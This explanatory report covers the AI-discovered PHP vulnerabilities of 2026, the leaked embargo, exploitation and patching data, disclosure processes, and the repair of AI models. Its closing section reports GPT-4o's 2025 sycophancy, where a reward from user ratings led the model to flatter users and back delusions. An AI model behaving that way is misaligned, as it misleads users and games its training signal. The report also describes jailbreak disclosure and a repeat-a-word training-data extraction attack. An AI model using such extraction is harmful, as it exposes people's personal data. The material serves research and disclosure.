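Wiz, a security company that Google owns, estimates that the free programming language PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* in Tom's Hardware.

In 2024 a PHP Foundation contractor noticed signs of a fault in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. If this happens while PHP is assembling a piece of data, PHP stops and begins to clean up, but the clean-up code treats the unfinished data as complete. Nobody had yet shown how an attacker could use this, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as forcing other people to rewrite their add-ons. The developers could not agree on one and gave priority to clearer problems, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*.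 The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the foundation later called the delay a structural failure.

On 30 July 2026 a Californian security company, Calif, began to audit PHP at the foundation's request, with funding from OpenAI. The audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, in which security engineers agree with a project's maintainers on what to examine, confirm what they find and help write the patches. On 11 August a Calif researcher using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported a way to take over a web server without a password. OpenAI's researchers identified the same cause that day. Wiz reported another route on 24 August, after its own search with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

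The routes led to two vulnerabilities. One was the memory fault from 2024. The other meant that, after a serious error, PHP could mistakenly use information from one visitor's request while handling the next. Both were in the core of PHP, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

The foundation's developers made the repair their top priority on 11 August, and it took about ten weeks because it required major changes to the PHP engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. That was within the customary 90 days. PHP's own contractor had noticed the fault in 2024, so no outside finder had set a deadline, and the fault then went unrepaired for two years. A deadline might have forced a decision, but it would not have given the foundation more developers, which is a limit of any model that assumes the vendor can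 pay for faster repairs.

The maintainers planned to publish the patches on 22 October. They gave them in advance to Linux distributions and other suppliers that package PHP for their own users, so that everyone could update at about the same time. The plan fell apart two days early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the sequence from the foundation's own account:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
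|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media, along with false details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that patches are coming and moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit at work |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier with early access, releases repaired copies of PHP |
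| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the patches |

### How the embargo failed

One of the first leaks was apparently innocent. A self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News to warn other people who ran PHP. The warning had reached him without the request to keep it quiet. He later apologised and said that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

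Chainguard's release was deliberate. Its co-founder Dan Lorenc said he had consulted several other researchers, told the group at once, and given the repaired software to the public as well as to customers. By then someone had posted what they said were the full details and two working demonstrations, though iTnews could not confirm that the demonstrations worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026). An embargo protects less once so much is public, so Lorenc's defence has some merit. But people who relied on other suppliers had to wait another six hours, during which attackers could study Chainguard's repair. The foundation was trying to protect users of every supplier, so it was in a better position to decide whether to release early.

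Fastly makes a similar complaint about another company, which switched on a filter for malicious requests across its whole network before the agreed date. Fastly competes in this business and has an interest in the criticism, but attackers can indeed send test requests to such a filter, see which ones it blocks and infer the flaw. Because no filter protects every server, they can then exploit the flaw on unprotected ones.

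PHP's emergency notice was meant to avoid giving such clues. It gave the severity of the flaws and the release time but no technical description, and told administrators to find every copy of PHP they ran, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026). This sensibly let defenders start work early, although it also showed attackers which program to examine.

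### Websites offline, and the attacks that followed

On 21 October the US National Security Agency told organisations to patch vulnerable systems at once or disconnect them, and many disconnected them. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the French cybersecurity agency asked for local government sites to go offline, including the Paris police site. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice about the flaws.

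Disconnecting a server is a workaround in Arora, Telang and Xu's sense. A ministry can close its website for a day, but an online shop that does so loses income. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) listed changes to settings that would block particular attacks, and warned that none of them made a server safe.

Attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers within hours. A day after the patches, the threat-intelligence firm Hunt.io had seen aggressive attempts but believed the criminals it tracked had not yet built a working tool, according to The Indian Express. About three weeks later, there were reports of millions of attempts but only a few confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* describes how some experts then called the threat overblown. Taking over a real server was harder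 than doing it in a demonstration, partly because the attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP.

That judgement may have been premature. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that by 19 November, suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government, and that a security company had identified dozens of compromised firewalls. It is also impossible to tell from the low number of break-ins whether the flaws were hard to exploit or the emergency response worked, since many of the most attractive targets had patched or gone offline.

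Somebody may have known about the vulnerability before the leak. *PHP2Shell* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, mentions an apparent attack on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers spread. The apparent attack could have come from an independent discovery, someone inside the embargo or a researcher's test. If it was a real attack, the ten weeks of private repair had already begun to leave users exposed to attackers who knew more about the vulnerability than they did.

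### Was it worth finding the flaws?

Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that nobody could have exploited the PHP flaws without AI, which would have made them effectively harmless. This is a version of an older argument about whether people should look for flaws at all.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned the value of searching for vulnerabilities and disclosing them. He studied public records of vulnerabilities and found no clear evidence that discoveries in a program became rarer as it aged. If a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws, removing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while announcing it gives attackers a way to attack anyone who is slow to patch. The search is then useful mainly when an attacker would have found the same flaw.

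Ozment and Schechter answered with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of seven and a half years of the operating system OpenBSD. They separated flaws in old code from flaws in code added later, because new flaws can hide an improvement in the old code. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since before the study began. People reported these old flaws less often over time, but the decline was slow, and half of the flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers are unusually concerned with security, so other programs may improve less.

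AI models could exhaust the stock of old flaws much faster, but PHP's patches do not yet show this happening. On 19 November its developers released another set, and the newest version alone fixed 18 catalogued vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. A thorough audit may be clearing out a large but finite stock, or the stock may be so large that a month's work makes little difference. A better test would be whether the same models find far fewer flaws in the same old code a year later.

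The PHP case offers more evidence on rediscovery. Calif and OpenAI found the same flaw on the same day, and Wiz found it separately within two weeks. These discoveries were not fully independent, since all three used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme. The shared model is worrying because if researchers with the same model tend to find the same flaws, attackers who obtain a similar model probably will too. Rescorla's condition for a worthwhile search would then be met. Tom's Hardware's point holds only while attackers lack a comparable model.

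Finding more vulnerabilities does not necessarily lead to many more attacks. In the Khaleej Times interview *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said that attackers had historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities and that he saw no sign of a rise. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, thinks that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. But Michael Daniel also said that demonstrated exploits used to take a month or two to appear and can now take hours or days. This makes it more valuable to find flaws privately and more dangerous to publish them before most users can patch.

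### OpenAI's five stages

When the PHP patches came out, OpenAI proposed a standard process for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its effects, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
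2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, for example, or a security company might write filters for malicious requests.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is public, responders publish guidance and keep helping those who have to install it.

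Whether an organisation hears early depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Each participant receives only what its work requires, which may be a few signs of an attack to watch for or a complete exploit. The maintainers have the final say. They would reconsider the timetable if information about the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it, a public change to the code revealed it, or a stalled repair left users in growing danger.

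Much of this already happened with PHP. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI and its partners involved the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and foreign governments. That makes the plan practical, but its weakest point has already failed once. If every organisation that gets early notice has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 63% with a hundred. Telling most of them late, as stage four does, gives each less time to leak, but it wouldn't stop someone like the consultant's contact, who passed on the news without knowing it was secret.

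OpenAI says it has not decided how to weigh broad notice against the risk of leaks. It has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice on this, on how long the private period should last, and on how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates. Unsupported versions are a large problem for PHP, which normally supports only recent ones, though in October it made an exception and supplied basic repairs for three older versions.

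A more unusual question is whether governments or operators should exploit a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or may lawfully manage but can no longer log in to. OpenAI imagines a service that could eventually scan the whole internet continuously and either alert a website's owner or repair the site directly. Such repairs would fix sites whose owners never read warnings. They could also break working websites, and would make it harder for victims to tell a helpful intruder from a hostile one.

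The proposal is weaker on conflicts of interest. Early notice is commercially valuable because a security company that can announce protection on the first day will win customers from one that cannot. Involving governments creates a similar conflict because some agencies that defend computers also break into foreign ones and could use the flaw before the patch is released. OpenAI paid for the PHP audit, made the model that found the flaws and helped coordinate the response, and it also sells cybersecurity services. Leaving the final decision to the maintainers is a reasonable safeguard, but PHP has few maintainers, and they had already struggled to decide on a fix. A neutral coordinator with its own staff would suit them better.

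Maintainers also need to tell real reports from noise. From July onwards, the PHP developers published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Eight days after Calif's report, the PHP Foundation published *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), which reassures other projects that a private report is a head start and that they have time to check it. This is right for most reports, but how much time they have depends on who else can run the same search.

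### Flaws in AI models

People who find flaws in AI models have no procedure as settled as the one for software flaws. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually printed passages from its training data, including personal contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days, a deadline borrowed from software security, before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

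*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explained why borrowing the rest of the system is harder. One difficulty is that a single flaw may affect several developers' models. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, often also works on competing models. A tester who reports it to only one company leaves the others exposed, and the companies that build products on those models may also need to know.

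Many developers forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, so even a tester acting in good faith could lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. Some testers therefore keep quiet, and others post the jailbreak on social media, where attackers can read it too. Testers who want to report privately may find no obvious place to send the report, or may find that the channel accepts only conventional security flaws.

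Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form and a set of rules for testers. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who followed the rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and product maker it might concern. This would do for models roughly what CERT/CC and the CVE catalogue do for software.

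Developers have since built parts of this. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. But testers had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, so a tester who succeeded could not warn another developer whose model had the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could pass on such a warning under their agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, but an outside tester cannot use that agreement directly.

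The CVE catalogue does not fill the gap either. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* covers technical flaws in its products but excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and ways around its usage rules. OpenAI wants people to report those through separate channels. One practical reason for the separation is that CVE entries suit flaws that a new version removes, whereas a jailbreak may work only on some attempts, and a developer may not be able to remove it completely. But without a common number or record, a second developer cannot easily find out that somebody has already reported the problem to the first.

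Shevlane and Dafoe's factors suggest treating hosted and open-weight models differently. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter for everyone at once, so a private report with a deadline makes sense. Nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model warns the companies that use it, but also gives a lasting tool to anyone who wants to misuse it. The tester may do better to tell those companies privately and publish only a general description, even though some companies will then never hear the details.

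## From patch to protection: the speed of repair

A patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it. Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can learn from it what was wrong. The harm a flaw does therefore depends on how quickly defenders find it, fix it and install the patch, and on how soon attackers have an exploit.

### Discovery, patch, exploit, installation

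Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web server on 1 March and tells the vendor, which publishes a patch on 1 May. A bank installs the patch on 3 May, a day before a criminal finishes a working exploit. A hospital installs it on 20 June, after nearly seven weeks of exposure to the exploit, and a small shop never installs it and stays exposed indefinitely. If the criminal had found the flaw first, even the bank would have had little defence before the patch came out except to switch the server off. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before the vendor knows about it.

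AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws much more than their repair. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models had made 23,019 findings under Project Glasswing, which looks for flaws in important software. Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, tracked 1,611 of them against a 90-day disclosure deadline and counted only 27 released patches by 21 July. The number may have been higher, since Anthropic had not updated its public ledger. Well-staffed vendors can fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 for a single release of its Firefox browser with help from Anthropic's models, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

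To measure how soon attacks follow a flaw's publication, researchers use catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA keeps one and VulnCheck keeps a broader one. The table compares the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) with 1,732 from CISA's catalogue. Heaton (2026) analysed those 1,732 for a small consultancy in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*.

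| Time from publication to known exploitation | VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 23% | 13% |
| Within about a month | 15% | 19% |
| Later in the first year | 32% | 23% |
| More than a year | 30% | 45% |
| Median | 80 days | 242 days |

VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025, so attackers appear to be getting faster. Other measurements are far shorter. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

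These figures describe different groups of flaws. Rapid7 looked at 43 severe flaws that attackers had newly begun to exploit. That skews its figure toward short delays, because recent flaws that attackers will first exploit years from now aren't counted yet. CISA's catalogue skews toward long delays, because the agency started it only in November 2021, included many older flaws, and may list a flaw well after the first attack. Someone whose public server runs software with a severe new flaw should plan for three days. The median of 242 days is mainly a warning about old flaws left unpatched, and it doesn't mean that anyone can safely wait that long.

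Installation is harder to measure, because a vendor knows when it published a patch but often doesn't know who has installed it. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) gives figures from Synack, a company that tests its customers' systems. Those customers took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw in 2024 and 38 days in 2025. Organisations that pay for such tests probably act faster than most.

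Some organisations also mistakenly believe they have finished patching. According to SANS, a security training organisation, CISA found in late 2025 that agencies had reported Cisco network devices as patched after installing a version that was still vulnerable.

### What delay costs

A simple model shows how the two delays for defenders, writing the patch and installing it, add up. Suppose a flaw causes λ incidents a month, each costing s dollars, until a patch appears after T months. The loss up to that point is λsT. The number of exposed machines then halves every h months as people install the patch, and the incidents fall with it. Adding up that shrinking loss over all later months gives λsh/ln 2, or about 1.44λsh. The total is

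λs(T + h/ln 2).

If there are ten incidents a month at $2 million each, the patch arrives after two months, and the half-life is one month, the total loss is about $69 million. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table also covers the case where publishing the patch triples the rate of attacks on each machine still exposed.

| | Same attack rate after the patch | Triple the attack rate after the patch |
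|---|---|---|
| Patch after two months, exposure halves every month | $69 million | $127 million |
| Patch after one month instead | $49 million | $107 million |
| Exposure halves every half-month instead | $54 million | $83 million |

If the attack rate stays the same, halving the time to write the patch prevents more attacks than halving the installation time, partly because it saves a whole month. If publication triples the attack rate, faster installation prevents far more. The two prevent the same number when the attack rate rises by about 39%. Attacks tend to jump when a patch reveals a secret flaw, and AI is likely to make the jump bigger. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published exploits than to look for new flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of the attacks that used a public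 demonstration of an exploit began within 48 hours of its release.

The model also assumes that attackers know about the flaw from the start. If nobody does, the loss before the patch is zero, and a slower, more careful repair costs little until somebody else discovers the flaw. The model also assumes that exposure shrinks towards zero. With a half-life of one month, only one machine in 4,096 would still be exposed after a year, but some owners never patch. If 5% of the machines in the example stayed exposed, losses would continue at $1 million a month for as long as attackers kept targeting them.

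Attackers keep trying to exploit flaws years after they become public. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers recorded attempts to use flaws that had been public since 2017 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of vulnerabilities.

The model leaves out the cost of patching, including staff time and any damage a bad patch does. That cost became much more important in 2026, when organisations had to patch far more flaws than before.

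### The flood of 2026

The Register reported on 13 November that the number of CVEs published in 2026 had passed 100,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count that afternoon as 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, but both totals are more than double the 48,150 that CVE.ICU counted for all of 2025.

Forecasters had not expected this many vulnerabilities. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted close to 60,000, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 by the end of August, which leaves about 40,000 for the following ten and a half weeks, or roughly 16,000 a month. Google counted 10,740 in August.

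A CVE count is an imperfect measure of how many flaws people are finding. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and some have been adding old flaws to the catalogue. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) notes that in 2024 Linux's developers began giving CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted only 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, a rise of 8%. The public totals also miss some discoveries, because large cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

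AI is still the most likely cause of most of the rise. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that searches with AI had found a majority of the new flaws. By 9 November VulnCheck had credited Anthropic's own programme with 442 CVEs, less than half a percent of the year's total, so most of the rise comes from the many other people and companies that use AI to search code.

The number of fixes in Microsoft's monthly updates grew quickly. Krebs on Security (2026), which first reported the July release, counted at least 570 fixes. Microsoft's own count was 622, and another 428 fixes covered Chromium, the software underneath its Edge browser, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs*. July's 622 was more than triple the record set in June. September's update had about 972 fixes, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch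 release is a doozy* (2026). October's had about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*.

Other vendors had similar jumps. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 fixes, up from 309 the year before. A Chrome update fixed 433 flaws, up from 11, and Google's own staff had reported 401 of them, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). That is encouraging because vendors can often repair the flaws they find themselves before anyone else hears of them.

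The work of installing patches has grown less than these numbers suggest. An administrator can repair hundreds of flaws by installing one Windows update. FIRST predicted in June that the work would roughly double for people who maintain code but stay steady for those who patch running systems. Large companies often do both jobs, because they write much of their own software. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 14 October that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

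People close to the work disagree about whether the flood will continue. On 9 November The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that it had peaked. He knows Linux very well, but its developers have had many months to work through what AI finds there. Other projects may only be starting, and the number of CVEs across all software was still rising quickly that autumn. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told Reuters in October that he expected a couple of years in which "every single week it’s going to feel like the sky is falling". He also thought software would be cleaner as a result. Both men could be right if projects go through the flood at different times.

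### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, but estimates of the share vary widely. Google's analysts had seen attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and Michael Daniel's historical figure is 5% or 6%.

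Part of the difference comes from how the figures are calculated. VulnCheck takes the number of flaws, from any year, that it newly learned were under attack and divides it by the number of new CVEs, so the result can fall simply because people publish more CVEs. The result also doesn't measure how likely a flaw from 2026 is to be exploited eventually, because attackers have had only a few months to try. Zero Day Clock publishes both counts but deliberately does not divide one by the other.

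The absolute numbers are therefore more informative. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while new CVEs rose 45%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also found that attackers had begun using about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI, attackers had used 14. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, titled its third-quarter analysis "Discovery ≠ Exploitation". Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's head of intelligence, said that the explosion in discovery was real but that one in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

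The later figures are less reassuring. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. VulnCheck's total rose from 495 at the end of June to 1,363 in mid-November. If both totals count the same thing, VulnCheck was adding about 80 a month in the first half of the year and about 190 a month afterwards. Some of these are old attacks that VulnCheck has only now noticed. Even so, many more flaws are under attack, because the share exploited has held steady at 1.4% while the total number of flaws has grown much larger.

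Patching also doesn't address the most common way attackers get in. Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers had used a valid account with weak or missing multi-factor authentication, an extra check beyond the password, in 43.9% of the break-ins it investigated in 2025. A company that puts all its security staff on patching could remain exposed to this kind of attack.

### Triage and the backlog

When flaws arrive faster than people can fix them, the backlog grows. A team that learns of 100 flaws a month and fixes 80 has 240 waiting after a year. If it fixes them in order of arrival, a new flaw then waits three months. Hiring enough people to fix 100 a month stops the backlog from growing but doesn't clear the 240 flaws already waiting.

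Triage means deciding which flaws to fix first. If two of each month's 100 flaws are urgent and the team can identify them, it can fix those two immediately and let the others wait, which leaves the backlog just as long but much less dangerous.

The usual way to rank flaws is a severity score out of ten, which describes the flaw and says little about the system it is on. CISA's directive of June 2026 tells federal agencies to ask four questions instead:

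- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or full control of the system?

The answers determine the deadline. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. An agency has to know what software it runs before it can answer these questions, so CISA wants agencies to keep full inventories and get a component list from each vendor.

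Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, told a conference on 28 October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk. He advised agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have used. The exploitation figures support him. But he also said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw that could only crash a program into a way to run commands on the machine. An attacker with a similar model could do the same, so a flaw that was safe to ignore may need another look within months.

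CISA hopes AI can also do some of the sorting. Gold Eagle, a federal platform for finding and repairing flaws in critical infrastructure, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, and an AI system will pick out the incoming reports that deserve a closer look. This could remove a bottleneck, since people can now find flaws faster than analysts can check them. But the system will not write or install many patches by itself, and a sorting mistake could put a dangerous flaw at the bottom of a long list. When the White House proposed its new vulnerability programme in July, the technology newsletter Runtime wrote that it looked a lot like the old one.

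Software projects have to sort reports too. Since 26 October, curl has accepted private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity. Anyone who finds a lesser flaw must report it in public, where more people can help assess and fix it. Lesser flaws made up over 90% of the reports curl had received in recent years, so the change takes a lot of work off its few maintainers. But attackers will also read about these flaws before there is a patch, so the policy is worthwhile only if the flaws really are minor.

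Some vendors have made triage harder for their customers. In July, Microsoft stopped listing each flaw in its main update guide and instead gave totals for each group of products, with a short list of notable flaws, according to The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month*. Each flaw still has its own page, but an administrator who spent ten minutes on each of October's 1,400 flaws would need nearly six working weeks.

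### The November outages

A patch is a change to a working system, and sometimes it breaks the system. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, according to TechTarget's *Defective CrowdStrike update triggers mass IT outage*. The update specified which threats the software should look for. It did not repair a vulnerability, but it spread quickly for the same reason urgent patches do. In July 2026 Microsoft blocked one of its own updates a day after release because it was making Dell laptops overheat, according to security blogger Peter Bassill (2026).

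In mid-November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week. According to Hendrix and Faler, the suggestion that hurried patching was to blame came from the *Wall Street Journal*. The evidence varies widely from case to case. The causes in the table come mainly from an Associated Press story in HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*.

| Organisation | What failed | Cause given | Evidence of a link to security patches |
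|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance | A senior official blamed patching |
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Unclear, since Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update | Unclear |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug | Anonymous reports only |
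| FAA | Its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A faulty router | Weak |
| United Airlines and Marriott | Departures at United, sign-ins at Marriott | No detailed cause | None beyond the timing |

The NSA outage has the strongest evidence of a link to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, had not come back up as expected after being patched for the PHP flaws. Others offered informed guesses. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected multiple patches had caused the NSA outage. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, thought the rush to fix flaws had caused the outages in general.

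The claim that urgent patches caused the outages has weak support. HeadTopics' *Wall Street and NSA Reveal Tech Outages* reports that three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and NSA officials had privately made this claim to Congress. It also reports that the FAA blamed a router and stopped installing new ones, which sounds more like an equipment upgrade than a security patch.

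Large outages were also common before November. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) lists ten from earlier in the year, so the occurrence of several in one week may partly be coincidence. All the organisations said they had found no sign of a cyberattack. Patching probably caused the NSA's outage and may have contributed to a few others, but nobody has shown that it caused the whole series.

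Even one such outage affects how long an organisation should test a patch. Michael Daniel described the choice as weighing a 1% risk of breaking something against the risk of an attack that costs $50 million. If a broken system would cost $5 million, the 1% risk amounts to an expected loss of $50,000. Two weeks of testing that removed this risk would be worth the delay only if the chance of an attack in that time were below 0.1%. The chance may well be that low for an internal machine, but almost certainly not for a public server with a flaw that criminals are already using. An organisation can also install the patch on a small group of machines first and continue if they keep working. This limits the damage from a bad patch without leaving every machine exposed for two weeks.

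### Who installs patches last

Customers of large cloud services usually get repairs first, often without knowing it, because the provider patches its own servers. Large banks can hire people to install patches. PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps* reported that banks were already patching faster in 2026.

The slowest to patch are likely to be organisations that run their own copy of a program and have nobody assigned to maintain it. Many small websites use WordPress and similar publishing systems, with add-ons from many developers. Such systems accounted for 163 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. Some owners also keep equipment after its maker has stopped issuing patches. Daniel pointed out that old software looks free to keep because its risk doesn't appear in the accounts until something goes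 wrong.

OpenEMR is a free program for medical records. By its own estimate, it is used by about 100,000 medical providers, who serve more than 200 million patients. In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 CVEs for it, many of them through VulnCheck. On 8 November VulnCheck published a large batch and set up vulnerable copies of the program as decoys in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, and that intruders stole database passwords and installed hidden ways to return.

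All of these attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers may have been responsible. Attacks on decoys also don't show how many real clinics the attackers entered. But a clinic that took Synack's average of 38 days to install a patch would have been exposed for all of those 23 days. CISA's catalogue listed no OpenEMR flaws when Baines wrote on 4 December, so a clinic that used it to decide which patches were urgent would have put these off.

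Daniel advises small organisations to accept vendors' updates as fast as they can. That means skipping most of the testing a bank would do, and sometimes an update will break something. For a clinic with no technical staff, updating quickly is probably still less risky than waiting, provided it keeps backups and can work on paper for a day.

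## What can be fixed, and what cannot

Developers can repair a clinic's records software by finding the faulty code and changing it, and every clinic that installs the patch gets the same repair. AI models are harder to repair because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can point to the line that makes a model flatter people or help a criminal. Social habits are even harder to fix because nobody can send out an update that changes them.

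### A model on its developer's servers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace every copy without asking users to install anything. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. Users complained that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

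OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that was released and withdrawn within about five days. Staff began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that the model was flattering users too much. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

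The cause was harder to pin down. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not identify a single change whose removal would have solved the problem.

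OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
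- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the measurements looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also accepted that real use would keep revealing problems its tests missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement thin, compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a software outage.

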